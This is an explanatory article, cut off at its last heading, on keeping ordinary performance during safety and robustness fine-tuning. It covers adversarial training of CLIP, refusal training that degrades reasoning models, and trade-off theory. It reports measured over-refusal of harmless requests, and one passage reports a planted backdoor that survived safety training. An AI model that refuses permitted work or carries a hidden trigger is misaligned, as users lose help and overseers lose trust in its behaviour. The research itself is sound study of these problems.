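# Preserving Nominal Performance During Safety or Robustness Fine-Tuning

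## What nominal performance is and how fine-tuning can damage it

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general abilities from a large body of data. One use is to make models safer. For example, developers may fine-tune an image classifier to classify tampered images correctly, or a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning. This training often reduces the model's nominal performance, which is how well it does its ordinary work. Techniques for preserving nominal performance try to keep the safety gain while avoiding or reducing that loss.

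The *nominal distribution* is the range of ordinary inputs that developers built the model to handle, without attacks, harmful requests or unusual hazards. For an image classifier, these are unaltered photographs; for a chatbot, everyday questions; and for a household robot, familiar objects in a normally lit kitchen. *Nominal performance* is how well the model does on those inputs. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali et al., 2025) uses the term in this sense for image models, where it means accuracy on clean data. The baseline for comparison is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before safety or robustness training.

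*Safety fine-tuning* changes how a model responds to harmful or risky inputs. *Adversarial fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model on inputs that an attack program has altered to make the model fail.

### Losses, gradients and rewards

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. Training needs a loss function, which turns the model's output on an example into a number that is high when the output is bad. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

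The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all weights a little the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Only the examples in the current batch enter the formula. If the batch contains only harmful requests and refusals, a step can lower the safety loss and raise the error on algebra problems, and no term in the formula measures that increase.

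In supervised fine-tuning, a language model is trained on prepared answers. The loss is the cross-entropy of each successive word piece in an answer, so training makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined the two. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labellers, then trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of different outputs, and finally used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. More recent work also scores answers without a trained reward model. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program checks the final result of a maths problem, while a second language model grades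 answers to harmful prompts on four points, including whether the reasoning recognises the danger and whether the refusal offers useful advice.

Reinforcement learning can change a model greatly, so developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the model before this training. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here the probabilities that the two models give to possible answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable that distribution makes each answer than the other does. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they become more different. It also depends on which distribution the answers are drawn from. If the new model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 when answers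 are drawn from the new model and 0.51 when they are drawn from the reference.

### An image encoder under attack

CLIP is a widely used model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class ("A photo of a dog") and picks the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's. Many later systems depend on the same encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo join a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model, so any change to the encoder affects them too.

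An adversarial example is a picture that the model originally classified correctly but misclassifies after a small disturbance δ is added, although the picture looks much the same to a person. Epsilon (ε) limits the size of δ. Under the most common rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With ε = 4/255, a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most four units.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such disturbances. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. The attacker starts with δ = 0 and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. This repeats until the classifier errs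 or the attacker reaches a set number of steps. In the paper's tests against an undefended ImageNet classifier at ε = 4/255, the attack needed a median of only three steps.

Adversarial fine-tuning runs the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

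The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation within the limit, which PGD approximates. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Schlarmann and colleagues adapted this scheme to CLIP in FARE, which needs no labels. FARE trains the encoder to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. LORE, by Khodabandeh and colleagues, also limits how far the embeddings of clean images can move.

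Two scores describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly under every disturbance within ε. Nobody can check every disturbance, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a stronger attack may lower it. Khodabandeh and colleagues measured both on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a small version of CLIP:

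| Encoder | ε in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 59.8 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 1/255 | 56.6 | 0.3 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 52.9 | 3.2 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 42.6 | 10.7 |
| LORE | 4/255 | 50.1 | 17.8 |

Training against smaller disturbances reduces clean accuracy less but also gives less protection. Clean accuracy also falls on data not used in the fine-tuning. Across thirteen other image datasets, the average fell from 64.0 to 44.7 per cent with FARE at 4/255 and to 50.2 per cent with LORE.

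### A language model taught to refuse

The language-model case is s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of it, each for five passes through 1,000 harmful questions. One version used DirectRefusal data, which pairs every question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. The other used SafeChain data, which contains long reasoning instead. The harmful score below is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, as judged by an automatic moderation model.

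| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, the reference model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct, which had never had the reasoning training. AIME24 has only 30 contest problems, so the drop from 40.00 to 13.33 means the model solved four instead of twelve. MATH500 is much larger, and its fall of almost 43 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The form of the safety data evidently matters, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links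 the size of the loss to how far the data differ from the model's own way of writing.

### Two ways to state the problem

Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on harmful or attacked inputs. Let $L_{\text{keep}}$ be a preservation loss, which could be the error on ordinary tasks, or the distance between the new model's outputs and the reference model's on ordinary inputs. The penalty form adds the two:

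$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The constraint form puts a ceiling on the second:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\le\rho$$

In the penalty form, λ sets the relative weight of two losses that may have different units, and developers usually find a workable value by trial. The ceiling ρ is easier to interpret because it is the maximum tolerable nominal loss. However, it is harder to enforce, because training has to raise the weight on preservation when the model exceeds the ceiling and lower it when the model is below the ceiling.

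If θ* minimises the penalty form for some positive λ, it also solves the constraint form with ρ set to its own preservation loss. This is because any weights with a lower safety loss and an equal or lower preservation loss would have a lower weighted sum, so θ* would not be the minimiser. The converse can fail, because some solutions of the constraint form do not minimise the weighted sum for any λ. Such cases cannot be ruled out for neural networks.

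Either way, the formula protects only what $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures. If that loss is computed only on English prose, fine-tuning can still damage the model's performance in French or on code.

### The alignment tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper to use the tax metaphor, raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, but found only a small effect from the light methods it tried. Ouyang and colleagues later found a clearer effect when reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. They described this loss as an "alignment tax".

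As a quantity, the tax is the score before minus the score after on a fixed suite of tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

where Φ is the score on the suite. For s1.1-32B the tax on average reasoning accuracy is 30.91 points with DirectRefusal and 7.09 with SafeChain. The same subtraction for CLIP gives 17.2 points of ImageNet accuracy with FARE at 4/255 and 9.7 with LORE. Sun, Liu and colleagues use a variant for reasoning that counts a drop as it stands and sets any improvement to zero.

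The figure depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Against Qwen-32B-instruct, the SafeChain model shows a gain of 15.55 points, because the gain from the earlier reasoning training outweighs the loss from the later safety training. The right baseline is the model immediately before the training step under study. The tax also doesn't show what caused the loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list interference between gradients, poor data, badly calibrated refusals and the choice of benchmark as possible contributors.

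### Skill, refusal and style

A lower score can come from different kinds of damage. The model may have lost skill, so that it tries an integral and gets it wrong. It may also refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process on a server. An automatic maths test gives zero for both refusals and wrong answers, even though a model that refuses too readily may still have the skill.

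A third change is in how the model answers, with shorter working, vaguer advice and more warnings. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this change by comparing four safety-aligned models with versions of the same models that had lost the tendency to refuse. They used 1,800 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, in six languages, and a language model judged which answer was more helpful. On the prompts closest to forbidden requests, refusals accounted for most of the differences between English and the other languages in how much helpfulness alignment removed. On two milder sets, the difference in refusals was close to zero in most settings, but a gap in helpfulness remained. Where both versions complied, the judge's most common reasons for preferring one answer were usable detail and breadth of coverage, followed by correctness and clarity. The comparison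 is imperfect because Yoon and colleagues made the unaligned versions by editing the weights of the aligned ones and had no copies from before alignment for the main experiment.

Shorter reasoning is harmless if the answers stay right. But training on DirectRefusal's fixed, brief thoughts could plausibly teach a model to think briefly about everything, and the shorter reasoning would then reduce its accuracy.

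Fine-tuning can change an image encoder in ways that its classification accuracy doesn't measure. CLIP classifies images using only the direction of their embeddings, so fine-tuning could change the length of every embedding without affecting classification. LLaVA, which takes these embeddings as input, also uses their length, so such a change gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on. Schlarmann and colleagues give this as one reason why an older method of adversarial fine-tuning harms LLaVA so much.

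### Comparing models on two scores

With two things to maximise there is often no single best model. Take four invented ones:

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Ordinary tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 76 |
| C | 80 | 70 |
| D | 97 | 58 |

Model B beats C on both scores, so B dominates C, and there is no reason to choose C if only these two scores matter. No model dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto frontier. Moving from one of them to another improves either safety or ordinary performance and worsens the other. Which is best depends on the use. A tutoring service might choose B, while the operator of a public chatbot with many hostile users might accept D.

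In the CLIP measurements, LORE at 4/255 dominates FARE at 4/255, with higher clean and robust accuracy. FARE at 1/255 has almost no robustness but stays on the frontier because it has the best clean accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders in the table. None of the four models in Huang and colleagues' table dominates another. SafeChain and DirectRefusal therefore gained different amounts of safety and lost different amounts of nominal performance, and a method that improved on both would have to at least match the safety of the safer model and the nominal performance of the other.

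### Where to intervene

A developer who wants a better point than plain fine-tuning gives can act in four places:

- Loss: add a term or a limit that holds the model's outputs or internal representations near those of the reference model.
- Data: mix ordinary examples into the safety training, or train on answers that the model wrote itself.
- Weights: restrict which weights change and in what direction, or average the old and new weights afterwards.
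- Architecture: freeze the original model and train a small added part.

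## Why robustness and safety training cost performance

Safety fine-tuning can lower nominal performance because the two goals conflict, so that no equally safe model could do ordinary tasks better. Performance can also drop because training fails to reach a better model that does exist. For example, the weight changes that teach refusal may erase an older skill, a problem called forgetting. A better training method can prevent forgetting, but where the goals conflict, a developer can only choose a trade-off on the Pareto frontier.

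The CLIP encoders described earlier show that some of the loss is avoidable. LORE was more robust than FARE at ε = 4/255 and kept 7.5 points more clean accuracy, so at least that much of FARE's loss was not necessary for its robustness. The comparison doesn't show whether the rest was avoidable, and researchers have disagreed for years about how much of such a loss is inherent.

### A task in which the goals conflict

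*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

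When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong about once in 700 examples. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore far more accurate than one that uses only the first feature, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

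An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so its distribution is exactly that of the opposite class. The averaging classifier is then almost always wrong. The first feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

A classifier could combine the features in some cleverer way, but the conflict remains. Let u be its error rate on unattacked examples whose first feature is correct, and v its error rate on those whose first feature is misleading, both averaged over the two labels. Its standard error rate is

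$$E = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose first feature is correct. The classifier then receives an input that looks just like an unattacked example of the opposite class with a misleading first feature. It gives the right answer only when it would have misclassified that other example, which has probability v. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability u when the first feature was misleading to begin with. Accuracy under this attack is therefore

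$$A = p\,v + (1-p)\,u$$

Since p is at least one half, (1−p)u is no larger than p²u/(1−p). Substituting this gives

$$A \;\le\; p\,v + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,v + p\,u\big] \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,E$$

Robust accuracy is measured under the worst attack, so it cannot exceed A. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19. A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy has an error rate of 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 per cent. At 96 per cent standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76 per cent. At 95 per cent standard accuracy, the limit is also 95 per cent, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

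More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier and with the weak features made slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99 per cent standard accuracy but under 1 per cent robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95 per cent on both. It raises robust accuracy by more than 94 points and lowers standard accuracy by about four, a loss that is unavoidable in this setting.

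The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that photographs form one. For images, Tsipras and colleagues had experimental results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network had 92.20 per cent clean accuracy. They compared it with networks trained only on attacked images and with networks whose batches were half clean and half attacked:

| ε | Clean accuracy, all attacked (%) | Clean accuracy, half attacked (%) | Robust accuracy, all attacked (%) | Robust accuracy, half attacked (%) |
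|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 90.13 | 69.92 | 69.10 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 88.27 | 57.79 | 55.60 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 41.93 | 37.56 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, including clean images in the batch recovered 5.15 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.37 points. Forgetting cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy in this experiment, because the networks were trained from scratch. The results are consistent with a real conflict between clean and robust accuracy, but they would look the same if adversarial training were a poor way to find a network that is good at both.

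### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. An attack can succeed only on an input in one of these groups, so

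$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the split between natural and boundary error with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100 per cent. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50 per cent natural error and no boundary, so its robust error is only 50 per cent.

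The training method based on this split, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean inputs. The second penalises the model when its output on an attacked input differs from its output on the clean one. Multiplying the expression by λ gives the penalty form from earlier, with the clean-label loss as $L_{\text{keep}}$.

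Zhang and colleagues varied the weight 1/λ on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.53 to 44.68 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31 to 87.01. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy to 50.64 and lowered clean accuracy to 81.72. The first increase added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and the second added little more than one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

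The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't show that one kind of error must rise when the other falls. In the striped example, the two kinds of error conflict because the stripes touch. If gaps wider than 2ε separated the stripes, a classifier could put its boundaries in the middle of the gaps and make neither kind of error.

### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images with different labels are in four image collections. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

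| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | 2ε for the usual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

The figures for SVHN exclude three duplicated or very noisy images out of 73,257, and those for Restricted ImageNet exclude a similarly small number. All the distances exceed 2ε, so an attacker who can move images by up to ε each cannot make two images of different classes meet.

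Yang and colleagues proved that such separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore still chooses the correct class, so natural error and boundary error are both zero.

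The theorem doesn't contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their example overlap. The first feature is sometimes wrong and the normally distributed features can take any value, so the same feature values can come from either class. Yang and colleagues concluded that classes of real images don't overlap in this way and that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

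The measured distances are not enough to support that conclusion, because the theorem is about all possible images of a class and the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. In many dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the distributions behind them overlap. A sample from the Tsipras example would also pass the test, because with 10,000 weak features, two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, far above the 2ε of 0.12. Yet no accurate and robust classifier exists for that task. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argued that close images of different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and they built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

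The classifier in the proof is also impossible to build in practice, because building it would require every possible image of a dog. To see why trained networks fall short of it, Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with the attacked training accuracy calculated from the gaps they reported. Dropout is a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to help it generalise.

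| Training method | Clean, training images (%) | Clean, test images (%) | Attacked, training images (%) | Attacked, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84 | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, robustness weight 3 | 99.78 | 85.55 | 94.30 | 46.63 |
| TRADES, weight 3, with dropout | 99.02 | 86.43 | 84.04 | 49.01 |

A single network can evidently be both accurate and robust on its training images, but much of this does not carry over to new images, especially attacked ones. With TRADES, dropout improved both clean and robust test accuracy but left clean accuracy more than seven points below that of ordinary training. Dropout worked better on SVHN, where it raised the clean accuracy of robust self-training from 92.39 to 95.19 per cent, close to the 96.66 per cent of ordinary training.

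### Too little data

If the network fails mainly on new images, more data should help. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argued in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the trade-off comes from finite data. An attack that people can't perceive doesn't stop them from classifying a photograph correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew.

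Correctly labelled attacked examples can make a model worse, and Raghunathan and colleagues showed how with a linear model that has three weights. The true weights are θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and some value θ₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines θ₃ but not the other two. The learning method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets θ₁ and θ₂ to zero. This makes θ₁ wrong by 1, while θ₂ happens to be correct.

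Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, requires the model to satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second has become wrong. If ordinary inputs vary much more along the second feature, the overall error rises. With mean-zero, uncorrelated features whose variances are 1 and 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. One more correct example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all three weights and remove the error.

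The extra data do not need human labels. In robust self-training, a developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses it to label many more inputs. The robust model then trains on both sets and their attacked versions, so the ordinary model's answers constrain its predictions where human labels are scarce. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) tested this on a toy problem, fitting a curve to a staircase, and found that it removed most of the trade-off. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, the method improves robustness and never raises error on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled pictures from a larger collection, it lowered error on both ordinary and attacked inputs compared with plain adversarial training, and the gains were largest when labelled data were scarcest.

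The proof covers only the linear case, and a method can do better than adversarial training while still being less accurate than an ordinary model. When Yang and colleagues ran robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with labelled data alone, clean accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.1 per cent without dropout. Findings on the effect of more data are also mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but began to reduce it as the number of images grew. Raghunathan and colleagues' curve suggests that the loss of accuracy would disappear with unlimited data, but this is an extrapolation from one dataset.

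The argument about finite data is encouraging for fine-tuning because the developer already has an accurate ordinary model, the reference model, and can use it to label all available ordinary inputs.

### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues instead started with a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it to classify images from new datasets. They used only clean images and no defence, so the study shows how robustness changes as a model gets better at an ordinary task.

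The study covered 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while linear probing trains only the final classification layer. BitFit changes only the bias terms, constants added inside each layer. LoRA adds low-rank updates to the weight matrices. Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable modules, and IA3 learns factors that rescale the model's internal signals. At first, Li and colleagues attacked the models every 50 training steps, using PGD with ε = 1/255.

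On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 steps with four of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25 per cent near step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent by the end of training. Every method showed this rise and fall. A developer who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training past the point where the model was most robust.

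To compare methods, Li and colleagues drew the Pareto frontier through each method's checkpoints and measured the area under it. A larger area means the method offers better trade-offs.

| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | IA3 | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
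| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues concluded that BitFit suits simple datasets and that Compacter, which acts around the attention layers, suits complex ones. Their table supports the claim about BitFit better than the one about Compacter. BitFit has a large lead on the two CIFAR sets, at 81.5 and 75 per cent above the average of the seven methods. Compacter leads on each of the other three datasets by only 0.01, with BitFit second. The paper's text gives some of these percentages for the wrong datasets, so the figures here come from the table. The task alone doesn't determine how much robustness is lost for a given level of accuracy, because the choice of method also matters.

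Li and colleagues attributed the decline to weak features like those in the Tsipras example, which a model learns late in training to gain its last points of accuracy. They did not identify those features directly. The decline was specific to attacks. When they tested models on the same objects in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs, accuracy on those images rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off.

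### Refusal training and reasoning

Image classifiers have to be accurate and robust on almost the same pictures, but the harmful requests a language model should refuse, such as one for a poison, look nothing like the algebra problems it should solve. Learning to refuse need not make the model worse at maths. Suppose a program sent harmful requests to a model trained to refuse them and everything else to the reference model. The combined system would do maths exactly as well as the reference model, as long as the program did not mistake maths questions for harmful requests.

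Some requests force a tradeoff between safety and nominal performance. A toxicologist and a poisoner may send the same words, and the model has to give both the same answer, so it can't refuse the poisoner without also refusing the toxicologist. The overlapping classes in the Tsipras example force a similar tradeoff. But contest mathematics contains no such requests, so a loss of performance there should be avoidable.

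The losses that Huang and colleagues measured on s1.1-32B were nevertheless large, at about 31 points of average reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal's short refusals and 7 with SafeChain's longer reasoning. They repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same base, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Safety data | GPQA (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
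| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none | 55.56 | 50.70 |
| | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.10 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.30 |
| LIMO-32B | none | 49.49 | 29.50 |
| | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.50 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.20 |

DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point and LIMO-32B's by eight. The scores are consistent with a 198-question test, so the one-point drop amounts to two questions and may be chance. LIMO-32B was no safer after SafeChain, so its eight-point loss cannot be a tradeoff for safety.

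Short refusals may reduce performance more than reasoned ones because they could train a model to reason briefly about everything. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" Five passes through 1,000 examples train the model on that sentence 5,000 times where its reasoning should begin, and never on a long calculation there. The training loss falls just as much if the sentence becomes more likely after every prompt as it does if the sentence becomes more likely only after harmful ones. SafeChain's thoughts are long and depend on the question, so they continue to train the model in extended reasoning. When Huang and colleagues asked for a Spanish swear word, the reference model wrote over 700 words of reasoning, and the DirectRefusal model wrote only its stock sentence.

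The origin of the data may also matter. SafeChain's answers came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, and of the models trained on them, the DeepSeek model lost the least performance. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it is close to a model's own writing. However, the DeepSeek model's harmful score also fell by only 8.6 points, so it may just have changed less.

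The two datasets also produced very different levels of safety, which weakens the comparison. On s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the harmful score by 59.6 points and SafeChain by 29.6, so some of DirectRefusal's larger performance loss could come from its larger safety gain. A fairer test would train both versions to the same harmful score, then measure how often each refuses a maths question and how long it reasons. Huang and colleagues measured the larger loss but did not test its cause. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, and the results may differ for reinforcement learning.

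### Model size

An older result suggested that the performance loss would disappear as models grew. According to the literature review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models below about 10 billion weights worse at standard zero-shot tests, in which the prompts contain no worked examples. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved, which they called an alignment bonus.

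This finding is now mainly of historical interest. It describes one family of models that predates reasoning training, and only two sizes showed the gain. Other work from the period was less clear. Canale's review also cites a 2021 study in which the performance loss on one test, Lambada, did not depend on size. The three models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2025 have about 32 billion weights, well within the range where Bai and colleagues saw a gain, but DirectRefusal still made them all much worse at reasoning. The two studies used different training methods and tests, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier, but it shows that a large model can still lose a lot of performance.

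Canale's own contribution, a single-author preprint from October 2026, asks how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target as its size N increases. He assumes that the effort for each risk grows as a power of size:

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

Safety training effort grows more slowly than model size if the exponent α is below 1, but takes a growing share of a budget proportional to size if α is above 1. Canale first reanalysed public data on adversarial training of Pythia models, a family of open language models, used here as text classifiers. The computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10 per cent grew with model size with an exponent of 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing.

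Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The training needed to correct false answers scaled with model size with an exponent of −0.05, so larger models needed no more training than small ones. The exponent was 0.48 for correcting the models' stated risky preferences. For flattery it was 0.89, but the results were too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour. Training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trigger was known, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes.

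These figures are tentative because the pilot used one training method per risk and questions with only two possible answers, and because the exponents rose towards 1 among the largest models for the two risks with clear results. Canale registered his analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results, but he makes no claim about current frontier models.

More importantly for nominal performance, the exponents describe how much safety training a model needs, not how much capability it loses. A large model could need relatively little safety training and still lose more capability from it. Canale proposes measuring the capability lost when models of different sizes reach the same safety target, which would settle the question, but his two studies did not report this.

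## Distillation losses that match the original model's outputs

Output distillation adds a loss term that grows as the new model's output probabilities on ordinary inputs move away from the reference model's. It comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. In safety fine-tuning, the reference model is the teacher, and the student usually starts as a copy of it. The term keeps the two alike on ordinary inputs while safety training changes the student's behaviour on others.

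### One training step

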